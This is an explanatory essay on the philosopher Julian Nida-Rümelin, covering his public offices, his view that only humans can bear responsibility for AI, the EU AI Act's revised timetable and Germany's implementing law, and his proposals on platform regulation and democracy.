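# Julian Nida-Rümelin on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and German digital policy

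## The philosopher, his public offices and the EU AI Act

Julian Nida-Rümelin (born 1954 in Munich) is a German philosopher and a member of the Social Democratic Party (SPD). He works on rationality, ethics and political theory. From January 2001 to October 2002 he served under Chancellor Gerhard Schröder as minister of state for culture and the media. In recent years he has turned much of his attention to digital technology. He argues that only human beings can bear responsibility, and that elected politics has to govern the technology and the companies behind it. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on the subject, has taken effect in stages since February 2025. In July 2026 the EU changed the Act's timetable and Germany's own implementing law came into force, so earlier accounts are partly out of date.

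### His offices, past and present

Nida-Rümelin was a professor in Göttingen when he entered politics in July 1998 as head of Munich's department of arts and culture. In January 2001 he joined the federal government as the second holder of a post that Schröder had created in 1998.

Germany has no federal ministry of culture, because culture is mainly the responsibility of its sixteen states. The federal government instead has a commissioner, who ranks below a cabinet minister and has no vote in cabinet, but who funds cultural institutions of national importance and leads on federal media policy. When Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin (2001) made Nida-Rümelin an honorary professor, it gave his full title as minister of state to the Federal Chancellor and government commissioner for cultural and media affairs. Later biographies are less accurate. A press release for his seventieth birthday, bidt's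 *Philosopher, thought leader, former Minister of State*, calls him a "Minister of Culture", and a Munich theatre's profile, Münchner Kammerspiele's *Julian Nida-Rümelin*, starts his term in 2000, when Michael Naumann still held the office.

As an SPD member, he sat on the party's commission on basic values, according to Deutscher Kulturrat's *Ein Jahr Kulturstaatsminister Weimer* (2026), a statement by the umbrella body of German cultural associations. After his time in government he returned to teaching, and he held the chair of philosophy and political theory at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich until 2020. From 2020 to 2024 he was deputy chair of the German Ethics Council, which independently advises Germany's parliament and government on ethical questions and published its opinion on AI in 2023, during his term.

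His current posts are harder to establish because old profiles stay online. Some still list him as a member of the German Ethics Council, but the member list that the German Ethics Council (2026) published in June does not include him. He is now professor emeritus in Munich. He remains on the board of directors of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), which he joined in 2018, according to the institute's current profile, *Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. Julian Nida-Rümelin*. Other institutions, such as HeiCAD, the AI centre of Düsseldorf's university, shorten this to "director", which makes it sound as if he runs the institute. He is one member of the board, which Alexander Pretschner chaired at the time of the birthday symposium in December 2024.

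HeiCAD also lists him as rector of the Humanistic University of Berlin, a new institution that received state recognition in late 2022 and planned degrees in social work, humanist education and applied ethics. The HeiCAD profile is recent enough to mention a 2025 book of his. The Parmenides Foundation's undated page, *Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. Julian Nida-Rümelin, Staatsminister a.D*, also lists him as executive director of the foundation, which supports research across the natural sciences and the humanities.

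This background gives his statements on AI some weight, though of a limited kind. He has run a city department and led federal media policy, so he knows from practice what a government can and cannot do in a media market. His academic field includes action, reasons and responsibility, and any rule about who answers for a machine's output depends on these concepts. He also led an EU research project on the ethics of robotics, as HeiCAD notes.

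Nida-Rümelin has never held an office responsible for AI law. He left the federal government more than eighteen years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Ethics Council can recommend laws but not make them, and its deputy chair does not speak for it. The 2023 opinion is the whole council's, while his books and interviews express only his own views and those of his co-authors. On disputed points of law or engineering he is a well-informed outsider, so his claims depend on the strength of his arguments rather than on his authority.

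### The vocabulary of digital humanism

Most of his terms come from *Digitaler Humanismus*, which he wrote with Nathalie Weidenfeld and published with Piper in Munich in 2018. An English version followed in 2022. An enlarged German edition, *Was kann und darf KI* ("What can AI do, and what may it do"), appeared in 2023 with new chapters on ChatGPT and the metaverse.

Digital humanism, as that book uses the term, is the view that digital technology is a tool and should strengthen people's capacity to judge, act and answer for what they do. Nida-Rümelin calls this capacity authorship. A person is the author of her judgements, her actions and in the end her life when they come from her and she lets reasons guide them. He thinks people can lose sight of this in two ways. Animism is the habit of ascribing thoughts, feelings or decisions to software, as when someone believes that a chatbot is sorry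 for its mistake. Mechanism is the opposite error of seeing human beings as machines run by algorithms, as when someone takes a doctor's judgement to be just a slow calculation.

The announcement of his recent lecture at HeiCAD summarises the programme as "the exclusivity of human responsibility and the imperative of humane design". The first phrase is a philosophical thesis, and the second is a demand on those who build digital systems and those who write the rules for them, which in Europe are now largely in the AI Act.

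### How the AI Act works

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they place AI systems on the EU market or if their systems' output is used in the EU, according to the law firm Cooley. Most of the duties fall on providers, who develop a system or bring it to market under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work, such as an employer who buys software to sort job applications.

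A company's obligations under the Act depend mainly on what its AI system is for. The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices because they are so harmful, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems are legal but subject to strict requirements. They include software that ranks CVs, scores exams, assesses creditworthiness, examines visa applications or helps prepare court rulings. Where people could be deceived, the Act requires disclosure, so that someone talking to a chatbot knows it is a machine. All other systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk, and the Act adds no rules for them. The Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU in this last group.

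The requirements for high-risk systems make up the heart of the law. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider has to:

- assess the risks and reduce them
- use training data good enough to keep discriminatory results down
- log the system's activity, so that others can trace a result
- document the system for the authorities and explain it to the deployer
- make it accurate, robust and secure against attack
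- provide for human oversight, meaning that people can understand the system, supervise it and stop it.

Once the system is in use, the deployer must ensure human oversight, and both the provider and the deployer must report serious incidents. Human oversight is the provision of the Act closest to what Nida-Rümelin means by authorship, because it is meant to ensure that a person can judge the output before it affects someone's job or loan.

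A provider can exempt a system in a listed area from the high-risk requirements if it concludes that the system performs only a narrow procedural task. It must then register the system in an EU database. According to Cooley, the Commission wanted to drop this duty in 2025, but Parliament and the member states refused and only simplified the procedure. Without the register, outsiders would have had little chance of finding out which systems providers had exempted.

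Sorting by use works less well for a model that can both write cover letters and grade essays. The Act therefore has separate rules for companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These companies must meet transparency and copyright duties, including publishing a summary of the content used to train the model. If a model is so capable or so widely used that it may carry systemic risks, the company must also assess and reduce those risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies practical guidance on meeting these duties.

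The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Euronews covered the change in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission's AI Office can now request technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new timetable

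The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education were also due to start on 2 August 2026. They depend on harmonised standards, the technical documents that turn a general requirement such as "appropriate human oversight" into something a company can build and an inspector can check. The standards were late, and on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules and amended other provisions. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and the new regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

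European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and Cooley's comparison of old and new deadlines yield the following dates:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes; AI Office's enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
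| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ninth prohibition (sexual images without consent, child abuse material) | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the prohibitions, the disclosure duties and the rules for general-purpose models apply, and authorities can enforce them. The requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, do not yet apply.

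The wait will be longer for some systems than the table suggests. If a provider has lawfully sold a high-risk system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design is materially unchanged. Cooley gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. That is a long time in such a fast-moving field, and these are the uses that citizens can least easily avoid.

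The Omnibus also tightened the law. The ninth prohibition covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission announced its start in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban applies to providers who intend this use, and to those whose systems foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material because adequate safeguards are missing.

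The duty on AI literacy was weakened. The official text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still obliges providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but they no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Another change shifts power to the AI Office in Brussels. When the same company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the Office alone supervises that system, except in sectors such as policing, the courts and finance. ChatGPT fits this description because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models.

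### Germany's implementing law

The Act applies in Germany without any German law, but each member state had until 2 August 2025 to lay down penalties and name the authorities that enforce it. Germany missed this deadline by almost a year. The government's bill was on the agenda of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, for 11 June 2026 (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). The Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, consented in July after an attempt to send the bill to the mediation committee failed (Pappelbaum 2026, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*). The law, abbreviated KI-MIG in German, is dated 22 July and took effect on 29 July, the day after its publication in the Federal Law Gazette.

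The central role goes to the Bundesnetzagentur in Bonn, the federal regulator for telecommunications, energy, post and railways. It says it will oversee AI systems in sensitive areas such as the management of workers, critical infrastructure and education, and will also enforce the prohibitions and disclosure duties within its own areas of responsibility (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the agency, which forwards the complaint if another authority is responsible. The agency must also support the AI industry. It is setting up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which smaller companies in particular can develop and test their systems, and its service desk already advises firms on how to comply. Its president, Klaus Müller, calls the agency an "enabler" for the AI sector, and the law's full title pairs market surveillance with the promotion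 of innovation.

Some supervision stays outside the Bundesnetzagentur. The financial regulator BaFin remains responsible for the financial sector, and the states' media authorities remain responsible for the media. The same division of powers is why Nida-Rümelin held a federal office without a ministry. The states may also transfer their own supervision of AI systems to the Bundesnetzagentur.

The agency probably doesn't have enough staff for all this. Besides the AI Act, it supervises EU laws on online platforms, data sharing and political advertising. Moraht (2026) reported in August, in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, that the federal government plans no additional posts in the agency's department for services and platforms. The gap between its current staff and its officially calculated need has become very large. This is an awkward start for anyone who, like Nida-Rümelin, wants elected governments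 to control digital technology, and the high-risk rules will add to the agency's work from December 2027.

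## Why he holds that only people can be responsible

A supervisory authority needs someone it can hold to account, and Nida-Rümelin thinks this can only be a human being. In bidt's 2023 interview *Digital Humanism*, he said that humans alone bear responsibility, since machines are tools. He worked out much of the argument with Klaus Staudacher, a researcher at bidt. The argument starts from what people do when they blame or excuse each other.

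### The argument from reasons

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin (2020), in *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI*, compare two cases on a bus. In the first, the driver brakes hard and a passenger loses her balance, falls on a man and injures him. In the second, she drops on him deliberately and causes the same injury. Nobody reproaches her in the first case, because the force of the braking explains what happened. In the second, people expect her to justify herself by giving reasons in favour of what she did. They conclude that people are responsible for exactly those things for which they have reasons. These include actions, beliefs and even feelings such as hatred, since it disconcerts us when someone hates a neighbour and can't say why.

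Nida-Rümelin distinguishes reasons from wishes. If Peter has promised to help Fritz move house at the weekend, he has a reason to turn up even if he no longer feels like it. His mother's sudden illness may be a stronger reason to stay away. On this account, a rational person can weigh such reasons properly, and a free person can act on the better ones. The outcome has to stay open until the weighing ends, because if it were already fixed, there would be no decision to make.

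Andreas Matthias, in a book on machines as bearers of rights, argued that even a chess program meets the main conditions for responsibility. In his view, we understand its play best by treating it as wanting to win, it responds to reasons for and against a move, and it chooses between strategies. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reply that we also say a thermostat "notices" the heat, but only as a figure of speech. They argue that the program's builders and trainers gave it the aim of winning, so the good reasons behind its moves are not its own, and that in picking a strategy it picks only a means to that aim. A person can also ask whether she wants to act on a given desire, as does the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an addict who craves a drug but does not want to act on the craving.

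The missing ability is what they call strong autonomy, which means setting one's own goals by deciding on them. A nurse who is tired of the health system's shortcomings may retrain as a gardener. A care robot might learn gardening too, perhaps even unsupervised, but only if someone gives it that goal. They accept that machines can have weak autonomy, which means finding the best route to a goal that others have set. Current AI agents, which split a long task into steps and pick their own tools, would still count as weakly autonomous as long as a user or a company sets the task. Unpredictable behaviour would not make them strongly autonomous, just as the unpredictability of Vesuvius's eruptions does not make the volcano autonomous.

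In *Digital Humanism*, Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld (2022) add an argument about minds. They point out that a patient at the dentist may suppress every sign of pain and still be in pain, while the voice assistant Siri can sound disappointed without feeling anything. His essay *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI* takes up John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following precise instructions. The answers are right although nothing in the room understands Chinese, so simulating an ability is different from having it.

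Nida-Rümelin drew this conclusion at a press conference in March 2023. He said that people can use AI to widen their options but cannot delegate their responsibility to machines or share it with them. His statement appears alongside that of the Ethics Council's then chair in Buyx (2023), *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*. Delegating and sharing are both impossible because a machine is not somebody who can take on responsibility. Software that contributes to a harm helps explain it, as the braking of the bus does, but is not responsible for it.

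The bus example makes a good case that blame depends on the ability to give reasons. The claim that a machine's reasons always come from outside is harder to defend. Matthias, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, had objected that human aims come from outside too, from evolution. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reply that evolution only favoured aims that creatures already had, while programmers insert the aim of winning into a chess computer. This reply fits a program written by hand but fits a trained neural network less well, because training, like evolution, strengthens whatever tendencies happen to do well, and developers often can't say in advance which ones will emerge.

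Another of their arguments, from logic, fails as they state it. They write that no algorithm can prove all the truths of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", and infer that weighing reasons cannot be purely mechanical. But Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a mechanical search will eventually find a proof of every such truth. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing did show in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether it is such a truth, but nobody has shown that people can do that either.

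### If software were a person

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also argue from consequences. If a software system really were a person, with an identity, autonomy and responsibility for what it does, it would have dignity, and Kant's principle that nobody may treat a rational being as a mere instrument would protect it. Its makers could no longer alter it as they pleased, and scrapping it would be worse than the painless killing of an animal, which the law permits. Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher (2024), in *Philosophical Foundations of Digital Humanism*, write that switching off such a machine would be "as bad as manslaughter", and that we should immediately stop anyone about to build one. Yet people, including those who say that brains and computers do not differ in principle, turn off their computers and throw them away without qualms. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld take this as a sign that nobody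 seriously lives by that belief.

The argument works against anyone who wants to give machines duties but no rights. But it is weak evidence that machines have no minds, because people have treated feeling beings as things before, and with a clear conscience. The argument also leaves room for a purely legal kind of personhood. A limited company can own property and owe damages, yet its shareholders may restructure it or wind it up without anyone considering this manslaughter.

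Mechanism, the view of human beings as machines, worries him for a different reason. He and Staudacher write that if genes and stimuli determined every human act, as each state of a computer determines the next, the normative foundations of morality and law would be an illusion. In the interview with bidt, he says the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the first nineteen articles of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, are meant to guarantee people's authorship of their own lives, which would not exist if mechanism were true.

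Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld acknowledge that compatibilism, the view that a person can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything she does, dominates the current debate. They reject it because an author of her own life has to choose her goals as well as the means to them. Human rights may also rest on more than authorship, since newborn babies have them long before they can weigh reasons. In a footnote, Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin concede that criminal law would not necessarily have to give up the principle of guilt if people turned out to lack this kind of freedom. They firmly claim only that people would then not be morally responsible, and that machines still would not be either.

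Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin conclude that the law should not give any AI system the status of a person. It follows that every decision that affects someone must have an identifiable human being behind it who can give reasons for it. The German Ethics Council turned this second point into a recommendation.

### The Ethics Council's opinion of March 2023

In October 2020 Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, asked the German Ethics Council to examine the ethical questions that arise between humans and machines. The council published *Humans and Machines* (German Ethics Council, 2023) in response on 20 March 2023. Nida-Rümelin was deputy spokesperson of the working group that prepared it, and the council's press release (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023) lists Judith Simon as spokesperson. At the press conference, Nida-Rümelin presented the philosophical part and the passages on schools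 and public communication.

His influence on the philosophical part is easy to see. The council puts "being affected by reasons" at the centre of reason, freedom and responsibility, in almost the same words he and Staudacher use in their own chapter. It also holds that human reason always belongs to a living body among other people, and that software has no equivalent. The council concludes that software systems do not act or decide, and that responsibility stays with the people behind them, in some cases through the institutions they work for.

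From this the council derives its central test, which is whether a use of AI expands or diminishes human authorship and the conditions for responsible action. The answer can differ between people. Software that speeds up an office's work may give the staff more scope but deprive an applicant of the conversation in which she could have explained her situation. The council therefore wants each use examined in context, with particular attention to the people who have little power in it.

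Medical uses of AI often meet the test. AI can help doctors find breast or prostate tumours earlier and relieve them of routine work. Where careful studies have shown an application to be better than conventional treatment, the council says that all relevant patients must have access to it. Its other recommendations aim to preserve doctors' judgement. Developers should work with the medical societies, use data that reflect patients' age, sex and previous illnesses, and present results in a way that prompts doctors to check them. Doctors need training so that they don't lose the skills they have handed over to machines. They should also keep talking to their patients, who may otherwise feel treated as objects. Alena Buyx, the chair, added that replacing doctors completely would endanger patients and that staff shortages do not justify it.

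The council sets stricter standards for public administration, since citizens usually cannot go elsewhere. The more a decision affects someone's legal position, the more closely officials should look at the individual case. The council asks for binding quality standards, staff who know the software's limits, and effective rights for those affected to inspect decisions and object to them. It also suggests examining whether to reverse the usual duty to give reasons, so that officials would have to justify following the software's recommendation rather than departing from it. In all fields, it wants a person at the end of every technical process who is "both capable of and obligated to assume responsibility" for the decision.

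### When a welfare decision goes wrong

The council mentions AMAS, an Austrian system that predicts a person's chances of finding work again. Suppose a German job centre used something similar. A woman applies for a retraining course. She spent three years caring for her father, but the data list those years only as unemployment. The software rates her chances as low and recommends a refusal, and the caseworker signs it.

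The council breaks responsibility down into who answers, to whom, before what authority, for what and under what norm. In this case the caseworker answers under social law to the applicant for the refusal, before her superiors and perhaps a court. She could have asked about the three years, and "the system suggested it" is not a reason for refusing someone. If her manager gives her only four minutes per case and doesn't let her see the data behind the score, much of the responsibility moves to the manager. The provider answers for a model that treats every gap in employment alike, and the officials who bought it answer for not testing it.

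The minister is also politically responsible, even without having made a mistake. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin accept this as a special case. They call it largely a fiction, since no minister can check every file, but one that makes public control effective. The software is not part of this chain of responsibility, because the applicant cannot ask it to justify itself.

An error in policing can do more harm than the loss of a course. At the press conference, Simon gave the example of software that puts the probability that someone will commit a crime at 99 per cent. Nobody can know whether a particular man belongs to the remaining one per cent. An officer who acts against him needs reasons specific to that man and has to be able to give them.

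The council knows that this arrangement can fail in practice. People often trust automated results more readily than human ones, a tendency called automation bias. An official with the final say may gradually stop using it and sign off on results without judging them, and the blame may then fall on the employee with the least power to change anything. Stubbe, Wessels and Zinke (2019), in *Neue Intelligenz, neue Ethik?*, think that permanent human monitoring is unrealistic in the long run wherever an organisation uses AI to replace human work or to decide faster. The same doubt applies to the AI Act's rule on human oversight. Naming a responsible person only helps if that person has the time, knowledge and authority to reject the system's result.

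### The responsibility gap and electronic personhood

Matthias is concerned with cases in which, unlike in the job centre, nobody could have noticed the mistake. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in a building and changes its behaviour while in use. No manufacturer, programmer or operator can fully foresee or control what it will do, so he thinks it would be wrong to hold any of them responsible. Stubbe and colleagues describe this "responsibility gap" in the case of a self-driving car that crashes. The person in the driver's seat had no influence at the moment of the crash, and the programmer may have written only a first version of the software, which then went on learning. Matthias wants to close the gap by making such machines themselves liable under civil and even criminal law.

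The European Parliament considered something similar in 2017. It called for an examination of whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots should have the status of an "electronic person", responsible for compensating the damage they cause. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users would pay into a fund to cover the claims.

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reply that the gap need not exist in law, because there are already several forms of liability without fault. In Germany, for example, the registered keeper of a car is generally liable for injuries it causes on the road, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. They add that a robot has no money of its own, so any money the fund pays out comes from people, and a legislator can set up such a fund without inventing a new kind of person. They admit that one could introduce electronic persons for purely pragmatic reasons, but they don't see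 what purpose this would serve.

His argument that only people can be responsible is the most convincing part of his case. Treating robots as "electronic persons" might even make matters worse if a company could pass its risks on to a robot whose compensation fund is nearly empty. The AI Act takes the approach he favours by placing its duties on providers and deployers.

Liability without fault settles who pays, but a victim may also want to know who did wrong. Sometimes nobody did, as with many accidents before there were computers. Often, though, someone is responsible for an earlier decision. Whoever releases a system that nobody can fully predict has reasons for doing so, and others can ask whether those reasons were good enough. The council likewise says that judgements about responsibility must take into account the uncertainty under which people develop new technology.

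### Markus Gabriel and AI as a moral adviser

The philosopher Markus Gabriel argued in 2026 that AI can improve moral judgement. Stubbe and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2019. They expected machines to act more rationally than people, because emotions interfere with people's reasoning, and thought the machines' conduct could become a model for society.

Nida-Rümelin could accept much of this. Advice can improve a judgement without replacing it, and the Ethics Council itself notes that data-based systems can uncover human prejudice. A job centre might learn from its software that it has been turning down carers for years. The staff would then judge better and would still be responsible for their decisions.

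Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher insist that algorithmic systems must never make ethical decisions. They argue that such systems optimise outcomes, whereas liberal constitutions protect individual rights even where violating them would bring better results overall. They also argue that programmers cannot list in advance everything that may matter morally. Both reasons fit older, hand-written software better than today's language models, which don't work through a list of cases and can learn to treat rights as limits. They add that proper moral practice is impossible without feelings and a moral sense. That may be true of a moral agent, but it doesn't show that advice from a machine must be bad, just as it doesn't show that advice from a book must be.

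### Whether the law needs a theory of machine minds

Most of the legal conclusions do not depend on whether a machine has a mind. An employer can be liable for what an employee does at work even though the employee has a mind, and a company is a legal person without having one. Legislators could therefore make people liable for AI whether or not it thinks. People own the systems, profit from them and can change them, which is enough practical reason to hold them liable.

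The claims about minds matter more for blame and punishment. Punishing a machine would be pointless if it cannot understand what it did or regret it, so Matthias's proposal for criminal law depends on the philosophical argument. The claims also affect what people owe to machines, which liability rules do not settle.

Nida-Rümelin's position on future machines varies between texts. He and Staudacher do not rule out that AI systems in the distant future might have the reason, freedom and autonomy that responsibility requires, though such systems would have to be very different from present ones. The council's opinion is similarly cautious and rejects personhood for machines now and for the foreseeable future. Buyx was blunter at the press conference. She asked whether machine intelligence could ever equal human intelligence and whether future machines could act with intentions in the full sense,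 and gave the short answer "no". Liability law does not depend on that answer. If it proved wrong, people could remain liable for what their machines do, but by Nida-Rümelin's argument they would no longer be free to alter the machines or switch them off.

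## Elected politics and the power of technology companies

If only people can be responsible, people also have to answer for the rules that govern technology. Nida-Rümelin thinks that in a democracy this is a task for citizens and the politicians they elect, and that they should not leave it to companies. He made this case at length in *Demokratie in der digitalen Transformation* ("Democracy in the digital transformation"), a 2022 study commissioned by the Körber Foundation in Hamburg.

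### Why citizens should set the rules

Nida-Rümelin starts from the idea of authorship, which he extends from the individual to the community. A community is autonomous when reasons guide its members in shaping their common institutions. Democracy is the form of collective self-determination that treats all citizens as free and equal. He specifies "free and equal" because subjects could also agree to obey a prince whom they all consider uniquely wise. Citizens are equal in the sense that their differences in talent and effort are too small to entitle any of them to rule over the rest.

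In a May 2021 keynote, which Bogner, Decker and colleagues (2022) published in *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Demokratie*, Nida-Rümelin said that a state is legitimate if its citizens could reasonably agree to its order as a whole. They would not agree to an order in which a majority could enslave a minority, or in which they could lose control of their lives through illness or unemployment. He therefore counts individual rights and the welfare state as parts of democracy. In his view, majority voting has the more modest role of settling disputes so that the state can act, and winning a vote does not by itself make a decision legitimate.

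The owners of large platforms decide how millions of citizens find news and discuss politics, although nobody elected them and users have few alternatives. Nida-Rümelin takes the example of Twitter, which shut down Donald Trump's account after the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He thinks Trump's posts had fuelled the attack, but he asks whether private companies with near-monopolies should decide who may speak, and by what criteria. He also rejects the idea that a society can only adapt to digital technology, since people make the technology and can therefore shape it.

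He calls this loss of public control unique in industrial history and says that even in the late nineteenth century states kept control of infrastructure. That is an exaggeration. In the United States, private companies owned the railways, and a private company, Western Union, dominated the telegraph. But the American case also supports his argument, since Congress began to regulate the railways in 1887.

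Nida-Rümelin's own theory limits what elected politicians may do to a platform. If individual rights are part of democracy, a majority that regulates platforms still has to respect their users' freedom of speech and their owners' property.

### Against direct digital democracy

Someone who distrusts both companies and parliaments might want citizens to govern directly online. The best-known design is liquid democracy, in which citizens vote on each question themselves or delegate their vote to someone they consider better informed, who may delegate it again. The old practical objection was that the citizens of a modern state cannot all meet in one place. Nida-Rümelin accepts that software has removed this obstacle, so he has to argue against the idea itself.

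Nida-Rümelin uses "populism" to mean turning the public's current mood directly into decisions. Voters might cut a tax in March, expand the service it pays for in June, and end up with a combination that few of them want. He thinks parliaments, courts and the separation of powers make this less likely, though they cannot rule it out.

He also appeals to the mathematics of collective choice. Suppose three neighbours have money for one project. Anna ranks the pool first, then the library, then the park. Ben prefers the library, then the park, then the pool. Carla prefers the park, then the pool, then the library. By two votes to one, the pool beats the library, the library beats the park, and the park beats the pool. If they vote on the pool against the library first and then put the winner up against the park, they get a park. If they start with the library against the park and put that winner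 up against the pool, they get a pool. The order of the votes decides the result, even though everyone's preferences stay the same.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is general. With three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three modest conditions: the group prefers one option to another if everyone does, its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no single person dictates the result. Nida-Rümelin concludes that democracy cannot consist in converting citizens' preferences directly into decisions. In Bogner and colleagues, he adds that with a thousand voters and a thousand options, a cycle like the neighbours' is practically certain.

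This proves less than he thinks. The near-certainty of a cycle depends on assuming that every ranking is equally likely. Even then, the chance of a cycle with only three options stays below ten per cent however many people vote. A yes-or-no referendum cannot produce a cycle. Most importantly, Arrow's theorem applies to the Bundestag as much as to an online assembly, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer one to the other. Nida-Rümelin also blames logic for the failure of experiments with online voting by the German Pirate Party and Italy's Five Star Movement. But the Five Star Movement split from its platform, Rousseau, in 2021 after a dispute over money and members' data.

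His remaining objection is about competence. He calls it the most delicate because opponents of democracy have used it too. He answers that sensible people know the limits of their own judgement. Citizens can hold all the authority and still want advice from lawyers, economists and others before they decide, and constant online voting would leave no room for this. With the point about populism, this is a good argument against abolishing parliaments, but not against occasional referendums, which Switzerland has long combined with a parliament.

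Nida-Rümelin wants to use digital tools to strengthen representative democracy. Residents could tell local authorities what they know about their district, and citizens' councils could open to everyone online. One of his examples is abgeordnetenwatch.de, a website where people ask members of parliament public questions. It had 2.3 million visitors in 2020, and members answer about 80 per cent of the questions on average. But he concedes that journalists and campaign groups are now its main users. Access is also uneven, as 21 per cent of Germans aged 65 to 74 had never been online by 2021.

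### How concentrated the German internet is

Nida-Rümelin writes that a few technology giants each cover more than 90 per cent of their field, but cites no source. *Digital Monopolies* (2025), an article from the University of Cologne, contains detailed figures for Germany. Martin Andree and Timo Thomsen collected the data in the second half of 2019 by tracking, for three months, what a representative panel of 16,000 people did on their computers, phones and tablets. They published the data in a book in 2020. Most other studies ask people about their habits, which can lead them to overstate how much time they spend with respected news brands.

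| What Andree and Thomsen measured | Share of usage time |
|---|---|
| Google, among search engines | 88% |
| Facebook and Instagram, among social media | 85% |
| YouTube, among free video services | 78% |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Apple, of all digital use | 45.8% |
| The same four companies, among people aged 14 to 29 | 56.7% |

More than 16 million German domains existed, but the panel visited only about 132,000 domains. Traffic across these had a Gini coefficient of 0.988, where 0 means that all sites get equal traffic and 1 means that a single site gets all of it. However, with so many tiny sites in the count, the coefficient would be close to 1 even if ten rival companies shared all the traffic equally.

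The shares in individual markets are better evidence, and they largely support him, though all three are below his figure of 90 per cent. *Digital Monopolies* argues that such concentration changes little over time. That may hold for search, but the measurement predates TikTok's rise and ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't show how concentrated these markets are in 2026.

### His demands on platforms

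Nida-Rümelin wants the EU to develop its laws until Europeans no longer depend one-sidedly on a few global technology monopolies, but he does not say which legal tools should achieve this. German media law limits any one television company to 30 per cent of viewers, and *Digital Monopolies* proposes the same limit for search, social media and free video. It also proposes open standards so that users could take their posts and followers to a competitor. In *Grenzen digitaler Demoi*, a chapter in a volume that Nida-Rümelin co-edited, Oldenbourg (2024) proposes letting states break up corporations that own several platforms.

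A further demand is to end what Nida-Rümelin calls the "expropriation" of users' data. The word is imprecise, since German law does not treat personal data as property and users keep the data that a platform copies. But they lose control over who knows what about them. The Federal Constitutional Court has protected this control since 1983 as the right to informational self-determination.

At the same time, he wants more people to be able to use the data, so that researchers could develop medicines and towns could plan their services better. He proposes common ownership of the most important data collections and says that simple mechanisms could give universities and charities anonymised access while keeping companies out. He underestimates the difficulty. A few places and times are often enough to identify someone in supposedly anonymous location data. And if taking data without real consent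 is expropriation when a company does it, a town needs a good justification for doing the same. Public benefit can justify it, but only if the law defines the purpose narrowly and someone checks that the town keeps to it.

He also wants to extend some duties of broadcasters to social media. He argues that conversation works only if people mostly say what they believe, trust one another and try to get the facts right. Neighbours stop trusting a habitual liar, but such sanctions have little effect online, so the law has to help. In 1986 the Constitutional Court required broadcasters to maintain a minimum of balance, objectivity and mutual respect. Nida-Rümelin would apply this standard to news feeds, because selecting posts by algorithm serves the same function as editing. Private messages would stay exempt. Platforms would also have to disclose how their algorithms select news, and users could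 choose a feed that is not personalised or that shows them opposing views.

The choice of feed is the best part of this proposal because it leaves the decision to the user. The EU later adopted a similar rule in its Digital Services Act, which since August 2023 has required the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. A duty of balance is riskier. A broadcaster is responsible for its whole programme, while a feed consists largely of posts by private people, who are entitled to be one-sided. Some authority would have to decide whether a feed full of posts by climate scientists also needs a sceptic. Oldenbourg warns against letting state officials impose their own idea of how an autonomous person should use media, and wants elected representatives of the users to share in such decisions.

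Yet companies already make judgements of this kind every day. In his statements for the Ethics Council in Buyx, Nida-Rümelin describes how platforms use staff and software to delete posts that are illegal or that they consider harmful. They weigh free speech against civility by their own rules, and they may delete too much. He asks whether society wants to leave such important decisions to commercial corporations. Citizens can at least challenge a public rule in court and vote out the government that made it.

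### A public alternative

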